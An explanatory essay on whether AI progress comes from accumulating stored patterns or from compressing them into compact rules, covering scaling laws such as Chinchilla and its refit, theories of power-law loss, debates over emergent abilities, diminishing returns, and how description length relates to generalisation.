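# Scaling and Conceptual Compression as Explanations of AI Progress, and What Each Predicts About Generalisation

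## The two explanations and where they disagree

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and coding agents, have become far more capable as developers have made them larger and trained them on more data with more computing power. Researchers disagree about what a network gains from this growth. The accumulation account is that a larger network does better mainly because it stores more separate patterns, such as facts, turns of phrase and tricks for particular kinds of problem. A rival account attributes the important gains to conceptual compression, in which one compact rule or concept replaces many separate patterns and can generate them all. A third account is that growth in size and data causes a network to find such rules. The choice between these accounts matters most when a system meets something unlike its training data, because a rule may still apply there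 even if the stored patterns don't.

### How a language model learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The connection strengths, or weights, make up nearly all of the network's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Training begins with random values. An algorithm shows the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of a network for images, in which the first layers might detect edges and deeper layers might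 combine edges into faces or objects. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a network.

A language model goes through two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a very large body of text. The measure of success is prediction loss, the model's average surprise at the token that really came next:

L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

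Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to the true token xₜ given the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of one half adds one bit to the sum, and a token assigned one in a thousand adds about ten. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero on ordinary text because such text is partly unpredictable.

Post-training comes after pretraining and consists mostly of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for outputs they want, such as a correct answer to a mathematical problem. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. "Scaling" has therefore become an imprecise term. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on a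 machine-learning researcher's blog, the industry has applied it in turn to parameters, compute, data, reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning. Clear scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from parameters, data and compute, exist only for pretraining on a fixed kind of data.

A low loss on the training text proves little, because a network could achieve it by storing the text. Developers therefore hold back some data as a test set and judge the finished model on it, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin explain in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024). Success on cases that were not in the training data is called generalisation. Held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, but the data a model receives in use often do not. A change in the kind of data between training and use is called a distribution shift.

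Suppose a network trains on sums of numbers below 100, with every tenth sum held back. A network that has only stored the training sums fails on the held-out ones. A network can pass by combining rough rules (a number ending in 3 plus a number ending in 4 ends in 7; a number in the thirties plus a number in the forties gives an answer from 70 to 88) or by adding column by column and carrying. Testing on six-digit numbers would distinguish these two methods, because rules about thirties and forties don't apply to them, while carrying works at any length. A network may also learn a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data because of an accidental regularity. If every training sum with an answer above 100 happened to end in a full stop, the network might rely on the full stop and would make mistakes once the punctuation changed.

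Some writers use "generalisation" only for the harder case. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use it for success in situations that differ qualitatively from a system's earlier experience. Under that definition, solving the held-out sums would not count as generalisation.

### More patterns or fewer ideas

The rough rules for addition are close to what researchers have found in real models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traced which parts of several language models produced their answers to arithmetic questions. It found a small set of neurons, each responding to a particular pattern in the inputs, and a correct answer needed many of them together. The paper called this a "bag of heuristics" and placed it between memorisation and a true algorithm. This gives the accumulation account a concrete form, in which a better model would have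 more heuristics.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out a simple mathematical case in which growth has exactly this effect. Their toy network must learn a mixture of tasks, and each task has a number of features, that is, directions in the input that help to predict the answer. Task k turns up with frequency πₖ, and its j-th feature accounts for an amount λₖⱼ of that task's output. The authors prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the largest products

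uₖⱼ = πₖ λₖⱼ

A wider network keeps all of these and adds the next ones on the list, which belong to rarer or more intricate tasks. Nothing already on the list becomes redundant, but the set-up guarantees this, because no two tasks share a feature and so no single feature could replace two. The other side disputes that real data are like this.

Krakauer and colleagues state the other side most sharply. They contrast doing "more with more", which means explaining more phenomena with an ever larger set of contingent ideas, with doing "more with less", which means explaining them with a modest set of basic ones. Their example is the inverse square law. Gravity, the force between electric charges and the intensity of sound in open air all weaken with the square of distance. Someone who understands the law in one of these fields can apply it to another by analogy, changing little except what the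 quantities stand for.

Engineers gave the calculator many efficient procedures, and it does sums better than any person, but it cannot relate one procedure to another or modify one to make something new. Krakauer and colleagues say that it has capability but lacks intelligence. They add that a gifted mathematician is not a collection of calculators.

They tie this to a strict sense of emergence. In AI research the word has mostly meant that an ability appears suddenly or unexpectedly as models grow. In the study of complex systems it means that a system has come to allow a new and shorter description, one that still predicts its behaviour while leaving out the microscopic detail, as when an engineer predicts the flow of water from its pressure and ignores the molecules. The authors would use the term when at least some of five conditions hold:

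1. Scaling: adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
3. Compression: the system itself exploits compressed internal representations to become more accurate or more efficient.
4. Novel bases: the system finds an internal "alphabet", a set of elements from which it can put together the regularities in its data.
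5. Generalisation: abilities that arose on one task serve for different ones.

A jump in a test score does not meet any of these by itself. The authors also think outward behaviour cannot settle the matter for a language model, because training adjusts every part of the network separately and draws on a vast store of human knowledge. In the extreme case, which is the accumulation account taken to its limit, the inside of the network would match the data detail for detail and contain no simpler model. In September 2025 they concluded that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence in them remained unproven.

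Their notion of intelligence combines three kinds of efficiency that can occur separately: using few ideas, using little energy, and learning quickly from a few words of instruction. A network might have needed a million examples to learn the carrying rule, or use a great deal of electricity to apply it, and still add six-digit numbers correctly. Of the three, using few ideas is the one that matters for how a network performs on unfamiliar data.

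Conceptual compression is also different from data compression, which means encoding data in fewer bits. Any good predictor can serve as a data compressor, because a token it assigns probability p takes only about log₂(1/p) bits to store. Lower prediction loss is therefore better data compression by definition, and a million separate heuristics can achieve it as well as a single rule can.

### Scale as a cause of compression

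Krakauer and colleagues use "more with less" to mean explaining more with fewer ideas, whereas an engineer who scales up a model is counting parameters, tokens and arithmetic operations. A network could have more of all three and still need fewer ideas for each thing it explains. Scale refers to what goes into training and compression to something training may produce, so scale could cause compression, as the first of the five conditions already allows. Compression competes with accumulation as a description of what training produces, but it does not compete with scale.

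Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued for this third account in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in 2020. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, so a table of their sums would probably take less space than the procedure. Numbers below 1,000 make a million pairs, and numbers below a million make a trillion. The table grows with the data while the procedure stays the same size, so past some point the most compact way to predict the sums is to add the numbers. The size of the dataset and the size of the network both matter, because the table for a small dataset never outgrows the procedure, and a small network may have no room for the procedure.

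*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* makes a similar argument about text in general, though it presents the argument as speculative. Many people write about the same concept in slightly different ways, and fitting what their texts share takes fewer parameters than fitting each text separately. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) makes another argument, based only on the size of the network. According to the paper, flat solutions, meaning parameter settings where small changes hardly affect the loss, tend to be simple and compressible. They take up a growing share of all possible settings as the number of parameters increases, so training is more likely to end in one.

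There is some experimental support for this. Besides their toy network, Huang and colleagues trained language models of between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering, and the other was to add them in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half of which the team withheld for testing. The larger models learned the tasks from much rarer examples and also did well on the withheld half, so they had learned the structure of the tasks and not just stored examples. Huang and colleagues attribute this to retention. In a small model, updates from common material erase what a rare example taught before the next one arrives, while a large model keeps enough of it to build on. Here memorising is a step towards abstraction,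 which neither of the simpler accounts predicts. However, the withheld examples were of the same kind as the training ones, so the result does not show how the models would perform under distribution shift.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) measured how few bits they could use to write out a trained model. Among models with equal loss, the larger ones needed fewer bits, even as the parameter count rose a hundredfold. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bigger network simply stores more. It is weaker evidence that larger models learn concepts, because the length of the code doesn't show what the model contains. Qiu and colleagues also note that part of the advantage may come from the extra compute that larger models use in the coding itself.

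How far the accounts disagree also depends on what counts as a pattern. The appendix to *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses the example of instruction following. A model has been trained on countless questions with answers and tasks with solutions. At a sufficiently abstract level these all share one pattern, so nobody can show that a new instruction has no comparable example in the training data. If patterns can be arbitrarily abstract, the accumulation account is compatible with any success and predicts nothing. Testing it requires fixing the level of description, then asking how many separate rules a model uses for a given range of cases and whether they still work outside that range. The bag of heuristics uses an intermediate number of rules, since each one covers many sums.

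### Two senses of "discovering abstractions"

People who say that AI advances by discovering abstractions may mean one of two things. A network may form an abstraction during training, such as when it learns to add by carrying. Or researchers may invent a better method, such as a new network design or a better way of choosing data. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates the two by saying that people design the simple structure of the network and its training algorithm, while everything else about the network arises in training.

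Mixing up the two senses creates false disagreements. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) objects to abstractions that people build in by hand, but hopes that systems will find their own. He can seem to favour scale over abstraction of any kind, because he picks out search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit and tells researchers to stop building their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry into AI systems. He gives this advice because he wants systems "that can discover like we can".

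Researchers' inventions still matter a great deal. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* lists what was needed before making models larger improved results, including a suitable training objective, a stable network design and a good optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). It also attributes much of the advantage of tiny recent models over massive ones from a few years ago to better data. Such an improvement can be expressed as a compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which a better method or dataset cuts the compute needed for the same result. A large gain is not evidence that the network itself has found compact rules. A well-chosen collection of worked sums might help it learn the carrying rule sooner, or might just help it build up a bag of heuristics faster.

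## How loss falls with parameters, data and compute

Whatever growth adds to a language model, whether separate patterns or compact rules, it lowers prediction loss along a smooth curve that researchers can predict in advance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave this curve its standard form. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

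L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The loss is measured using natural logarithms, so a loss of 1 equals about 1.44 bits per token.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every next token, so adding parameters or data cannot remove it. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with unlimited text. The third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Because the models saw nearly all of their text only once, their training loss was a fair estimate of their loss on new text from the same source.

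For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 406.4 divided by about 4,870, or 0.08. The third is 410.7 divided by about 2,520, or 0.16. The predicted loss is therefore

L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically assigns the true next token a probability of about one in seven. The ideal predictor would assign it slightly more than one in six.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model of this size, called Chinchilla, and compared it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. Cutting the parameters to a quarter raises the loss by 0.03, but the additional text lowers it by 0.09. Chinchilla was also better in practice, correctly answering 67.6% of MMLU, a set of exam-like questions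 in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade parameters against tokens. The loss is lowest when a one per cent increase in either would reduce it equally, that is, when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best number of parameters then grows as compute raised to the power β/(α + β), which is close to one half, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

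Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had instead recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, Kaplan's team gradually reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) on the same schedule in every run, so a loss measured partway through was worse than the loss of a run designed to stop there. Second, Kaplan's team relied mostly on much smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best trade-off between model size and tokens shifts somewhat as models grow.

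The constants published for the corrected law were also wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, then fitted the formula again. The original constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the other two methods in the original paper also gave about 20. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required some 600,000 training runs. The cause was that the fitting procedure averaged the errors instead of summing them, and so stopped too early. Rounding β to two decimals made the published formula even worse.

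The new fit restored the ratio of 20, with E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. It gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, hardly different from before, but the amount that further growth could remove is only 0.16, compared with 0.25 under the original constants. The formula predicts the loss of a somewhat larger model well, but it is much less reliable about how far the loss can eventually fall.

Even the form of the law is not settled. *Skaling* (2026) tested a version that combines separate exponents for parameters and data, as in Hoffmann's formula, with an interaction between the two, as in Kaplan's. On one large collection of training runs, its errors for models larger than those used in the fit were less than a third the size of the errors from Hoffmann's formula. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to replicate their conclusions,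 and showed that ordinary fitting choices can change the result.

Weng's June 2026 review, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, still calls the laws "one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning". It presents them mainly as a guide to dividing compute between parameters and data, and treats training with unlimited text separately from training with limited text. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies only when text is unlimited. Even then, it minimises loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A developer who expects many users may do better with a smaller model trained for longer.

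When text runs out, the recommended model size rises sharply. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to models that train on the same text repeatedly. It adds a term for overfitting, which is fitting accidents of the training text, and subtracts one for the benefit of averaging several models' predictions. Under their law, the best model for 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations would have about 7,000 times as many parameters as under Chinchilla's, or more than 300 per token. This result extrapolates far beyond the models they trained. If it holds, it weakens Branwen's argument that a network finds the rule for addition because a table of sums would take too much room, since a network with 300 parameters per token has room for the table. Something else would have to favour general solutions, perhaps the greater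 share of flat, simple solutions in large networks, or the much stronger weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) that Vegesna and colleagues find such models need.

### The case for relying on compute

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton uses the history of AI, rather than a formula, to argue for relying on compute. The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. A researcher who assumes a fixed amount of compute can improve a system only by building in human knowledge, which usually works at first. But within a few years far more compute is available, and general methods that can use it overtake the system with built-in knowledge. Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search defeated the world champion in 1997 while many researchers were still trying to program an understanding of the game, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems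 built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Scaling laws quantify this argument for one general method, predicting text. They do not favour either account of what the network learns, because a network full of unrelated heuristics and one that had learned the rules of arithmetic would both be examples of Sutton's lesson.

### Why the loss follows a power law

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. With α = 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts the second term of the formula by about a fifth, whatever the starting size. Several theories explain why loss behaves this way, and they involve quite different accounts of what happens inside the network.

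Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and each token calls for one skill. Text calls for the k-th most common skill with a frequency pₖ proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and training adds skills in order, most frequent first. Suppose that lacking a skill adds the same amount to the loss on every token that calls for it. After the network has learned n skills, its remaining extra loss is proportional to the total frequency of the others:

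Σₖ₍ₖ>ₙ₎ pₖ ∝ Σₖ₍ₖ>ₙ₎ 1/k^(1+α) ≈ 1/(α n^α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the extra loss falls as 1/N^α. The exponent α is one less than the exponent of the skill frequencies.

The theory also predicts how loss falls with data. If a network needs a certain number of examples to learn any skill, then D tokens are enough to learn the skills whose frequency is at least about 1/D. The number of skills learned, n, is then proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the extra loss falls as D to the power −α/(1+α). For α = 0.34 this predicts a data exponent of 0.25, which is not far from the original 0.28 but a poor match for the refitted 0.37. The simple version of the theory always makes the data exponent smaller than the parameter exponent, while the refit puts it slightly above.

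This theory is the closest to the accumulation account, because growth adds skills to the list without replacing any. But one of those skills could be the rule for carrying digits in addition, which applies to every possible sum. The theory requires only that skills be separate from one another, so each could be a narrow pattern or a compact rule.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives scaling from a different limitation, the network's width. A network represents each feature of the text as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the width. There are far more features than dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions, which is called superposition. Their directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with each other. Two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference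 and the loss it causes. This hardly depends on how often each feature occurs, unlike in the quantisation model. Liu and colleagues found that loss roughly followed this 1/m relation in several families of open language models.

*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026) adds that another part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, the number of layers. The number of parameters, N, grows roughly as width squared times depth. If width and depth grow together, both parts of the loss fall as N to the power −1/3, which is close to the fitted exponents of 0.34 and 0.35. This is a better match than the quantisation model achieves, but it supports neither accumulation nor conceptual compression, because a wider network may hold the same features and keep them apart better. Packing many features into few dimensions is not conceptual compression, because it saves space without replacing many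 ideas with one.

Older theories derive the exponent from the dimension of the data. A photograph of a teapot may have a million pixels, but if only the camera angle and brightness vary, a few numbers are enough to describe each photograph. *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) treats a network as dividing such a d-dimensional space into patches and fitting a simple function on each. With N patches, the width of each is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error within a patch grows as the square of its width, and the loss as the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). Hoffmann's parameter exponent would put the dimension of text at about 12, and Kaplan's at about 52, so the theory needs an independent measurement of d before it can explain the exponent. The theory describes pure accumulation, because a larger network improves by using more and smaller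 patches, which it would not need if it had found the rule behind the data.

A more recent derivation, by Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), covers only the data exponent. According to the blog post *scaling laws*, the derivation assumes no list of skills and uses two statistics measurable in the text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more context. More data make fainter, longer-range correlations detectable. These statistics partly describe what there is to learn in language, but the network could exploit that structure with either many patterns or a few rules.

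The toy network of Huang and colleagues resembles the quantisation model in that it keeps the most useful features and drops the rest. They also argue that the scaling law by itself implies that large models learn things small ones never will. A small model with unlimited text still has a loss of E + A/N^α. With Hoffmann's constants, a model about ten times larger reaches a lower loss when trained on a finite amount of text in the best proportion to its size. With the refitted constants, a model about seven times larger is enough. Huang and colleagues use higher exponents than either fit, but the conclusion does not depend on them.

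In a toy setting, every network, including the small ones, could learn every task when trained on it alone. To test whether small networks fail on the mixture because they forget, the team withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps, then presented it in one concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small networks forgot what they had learned from each batch before the next one, while large networks retained more. According to the team's analysis, a rare feature survives only if it reduces loss more than the least useful common feature the network holds. A wider network already has room for the useful common features, so the threshold for rare ones is lower.

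The study fits the accumulation account because large models learn rare tasks as well as common ones. It also fits the third account because the models solved unseen examples of those tasks. A power law in the loss is compatible with all of these mechanisms, so researchers need evidence from inside the network or from a different kind of data to choose between them.

### Sudden jumps in ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many cases in which abilities apparently did not improve gradually as models grew. Gradual improvement might be expected if larger models only added patterns one by one. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In the best-known example, versions of GPT-3 with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters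 got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right, which looks as if the network had suddenly learned to add.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if every digit is correct. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to values of p of about 32%, 53% and 95%, which is a steady improvement across these model sizes.

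They supported the argument in three ways. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jumps largely disappeared. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to add did better than chance. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported emergent abilities, by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

The reply shows that a score can jump even when the network improves gradually, but it does not show that networks never change suddenly. A smooth loss curve can hide many sudden changes. When Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on many separate puzzles, the networks learned each puzzle abruptly but at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

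The p⁴ calculation also assumes that errors in separate digits are independent. They would be roughly independent if the network used separate heuristics for each digit, but in a network that carries, one mistake in a carry can spoil several digits at once. We could therefore learn more about how a model adds from the pattern of its errors than from the shape of the curve. For someone who needs correct sums, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, and the largest model did far better on it.

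### Steeply diminishing returns

Smooth progress can still require enormous increases in compute. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that graphs of scaling laws look impressive mainly because both axes are logarithmic. In Kaplan's results, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the amount of data as the 11th. Ord compares this with brute force, which means trying every possible solution in turn and also takes rapidly increasing amounts of computation as the problem gets harder.

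Ord adds that the Chinchilla results look even worse, because their curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. But any curve with a floor does this. Ord's measure includes E, the part of the loss that no predictor could remove, so it understates what the compute achieves. In Hoffmann's formula, the reducible part of the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.15, or −0.18 with the refitted constants. Halving that part takes between 50 and 90 times as much compute, not a million. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, which corresponds to roughly one halving of the reducible loss per generation. The returns still diminish steeply, since each halving takes far more compute than the one before and removes less loss.

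Ord does not conclude that scaling is a mistake. The laws held over a very wide range, there was a lot of room to spend more, and a small gain in accuracy can have great practical value. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that progress can stay affordable even as the returns predicted by the law diminish. This is because compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of work by the model, which leaves out how efficiently chips and software carry it out.

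Ord also claimed that better methods only reduce the compute needed by a constant factor (about three a year, by the estimate he cites) and don't change the exponent. This is now doubtful, because *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Wilson, 2026) reports changes to network design that do alter the exponent. The largest effect came from adding depth during training, for instance by passing the data through the same layers more times. A 7.4-billion-parameter model built this way matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of standard tests with about a twentieth of the compute, and the saving grew with scale. Reusing layers lets a network apply an operation repeatedly, as an algorithm such as carrying requires, without storing it again. This at least suggests compression, though a better exponent doesn't show which operations the network learned.

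Diminishing returns are weaker evidence for the accumulation account than the comparison with brute force implies. If the frequencies of skills follow a power law, each new skill is rarer than the last and so reduces the average loss by less, even when it is a compact and very general rule. The loss weighs a skill by how often it helps to predict text, not by how many other problems it could solve.

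### From lower loss to greater ability

This weighting is the main reason it is hard to infer a model's abilities from a scaling law. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to an addition problem. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of about 2.3 on those tokens, and one that always adds correctly has a loss of zero. Learning to add perfectly would lower the average loss by only about 0.0002, a tiny fraction of the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. A model could reduce its average loss far more by predicting forum slang better, without ever learning to add.

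Chinchilla's results show a strong but imperfect connection between loss and task performance. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. It tied on two and did worse on eight, four of which were college mathematics, formal logic, mathematical induction and logical arguments. A compact rule should help most in subjects like these four, though eight tasks are too few to prove anything. Loss also depends heavily on the text. Chinchilla's was 0.34 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 1.11 on a set of mathematical exercises.

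Some researchers now fit curves directly to abilities. *Universal scaling law* (2026) extends the approach from final loss to test scores, and from the end of training to its whole course. A developer can use such a curve to predict a model's score on a known test, but not its performance on problems that differ from those in the test.

In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren Millidge sets out five conditions for growth to bring steady gains at all:

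1. The objective must reward ever closer agreement with the data, with no cheap way to satisfy it. Predicting the next token does this well.
2. The data must contain structure at every level of difficulty, so that there is always something more to learn, and must not consist mostly of noise.
3. The network must be able to represent that structure and must stay numerically stable as it grows.
4. The optimiser must keep lowering the loss without breaking down.
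5. The hardware and software must be able to run training on a very large scale.

A model can meet all five and still learn the wrong thing. Millidge observes that when models were weak, better prediction of web text also improved their mathematics, because the web contains some mathematics. As models get stronger, better prediction of web text improves their mathematics less, because most of what is left to learn on the web is not advanced mathematics. The remedy is to change the data, for instance by paying experts to write out solutions to difficult problems.

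Larger networks can also rely more on shortcuts, because they can detect subtle accidental patterns in the data that smaller ones may miss. Millidge gives the example of a programming error that leaks a little information about later tokens into the input. Small models cannot use the leak and train normally, but large ones learn to exploit it and then fail when generating text, because the later tokens do not exist yet.

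## Why a short description should generalise

A scaling law doesn't show whether a network lowers its loss with many patterns or a few rules, but the difference matters for a mathematical reason. A rule that takes few bits to state and fits many examples is unlikely to fit them by luck, so it will probably work on new examples from the same source. The same argument gives no such assurance about a long list of special cases. Applying it requires a way to measure a description's length, and a language model provides part of one.

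### From prediction to code length

A code assigns a string of bits to every possible message. There are few short strings (two of one bit, four of two bits), so an efficient code uses them for likely messages. The best code gives a message of probability p a string of about −log₂ p bits. Prediction loss is the average of this quantity over tokens, so the code length of a whole text is the model's prediction loss times the number of tokens.

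Arithmetic coding turns a model's probabilities into bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the four-letter text AIXI. The sender and the receiver have the same model. The sender starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and divides them among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the sender keeps the stretch from 0 to 0.45 and divides that among the possible second letters. After an A, the letter I has a probability of 0.6, and its share runs from 0.09 to 0.36. After all four letters, the width of the remaining stretch is the product of their probabilities, and the sender transmits just enough binary digits to locate it, here 0101010. The receiver makes the same divisions and recovers each letter by checking which stretch contains the number. A more probable text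 leaves a wider stretch, which takes fewer digits to locate. The message is never more than two bits longer than the ideal.

Delétang and colleagues used this method with Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model described above, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. But the receiver needs Chinchilla to decode the text, and at two bytes per parameter Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. With the model included, the compressed file is 140 times as large as the original.

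Leaving the model out of the count would make the comparison meaningless, because a program containing the whole text could then compress it to almost nothing. The model's size matters less as the amount of data grows. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed news articles from 2026 with a 600-million-parameter model released the year before. The model needed 0.80 bits per byte of text, against 2.47 for the compression program zstd. Counting the parameters raised the model's figure to about 4,800 bits per byte for one megabyte of news, but Greene estimates that it would overtake zstd at about 2.9 gigabytes.

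### When a rule pays for itself

The minimum description length principle applies the same accounting to explanations. It recommends the rule M that gives the shortest total description of the data D:

L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and L(D | M) is the number needed to record whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Statisticians call this a two-part code.

Suppose a receiver already has pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 and needs only their sums. There are 1,999 possible sums, so listing the answers takes about 11 bits each. Suppose also that a rule for adding column by column and carrying takes 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of program. The rule gives every answer, so nothing remains to be listed, and it is shorter than the list after 2,000/11, or about 180, examples. For all million pairs, the list would take about 11 million bits, while the rule would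 still take 2,000.

A rough rule can be the best choice in between. A table showing the last digit of the sum for every pair of digits has 100 entries of 3.3 bits each, and might take 400 bits including instructions for using it. The table gives the last digit of every answer, which leaves about 7.7 bits per answer to list.

| Number of sums | List of answers (bits) | Last-digit rule and remainder (bits) | Full addition rule (bits) |
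|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 1,170 | 2,000 |
| 150 | 1,650 | 1,555 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 8,100 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 million | 7.7 million | 2,000 |

The list is the shortest description for up to about 120 sums, the last-digit rule from there to about 210, and the full rule beyond that. A learner that always chose the shortest description would therefore memorise first, then use a heuristic, and finally an algorithm. This is a numerical example of Branwen's argument about tables and procedures.

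In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether real networks behave like this. The description under each candidate rule has a fixed length for the rule itself, plus a length added by each example. Its total length plotted against the number of examples is therefore a straight line, and the rule that gives the shortest description changes where two lines cross. The team trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was small or large. The images offered three clues: the shape of the digit, its colour, which was simple to use but less reliable, and a watermark, which was highly predictive but required the network to memorise many patterns. As the training set grew, the networks switched clues in the order predicted from the description lengths. With little data, the shortest description used colour, a shortcut that would fail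 if the colours changed.

The ideal behind all such codes is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. No compressor can beat it by more than a fixed amount, because the compressor's decoder followed by its compressed file is itself a program that outputs the data. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so any practical code gives only an upper limit on it, and a long code may mean only that nobody has found a shorter one.

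### What a short rule guarantees

The link between short descriptions and generalisation is a counting argument. Suppose someone fixes a language for stating rules and then draws n examples at random. A bad rule may do well on these examples by luck, but the chance of this shrinks exponentially as n grows. There are at most 2ᴷ rules of K bits, so if K is small compared with n, probably none of the bad ones gets lucky. The result is known as the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

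true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here K is the length of the rule's description in a code where no description is the beginning of another. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) states the bound with Kolmogorov complexity in place of K.

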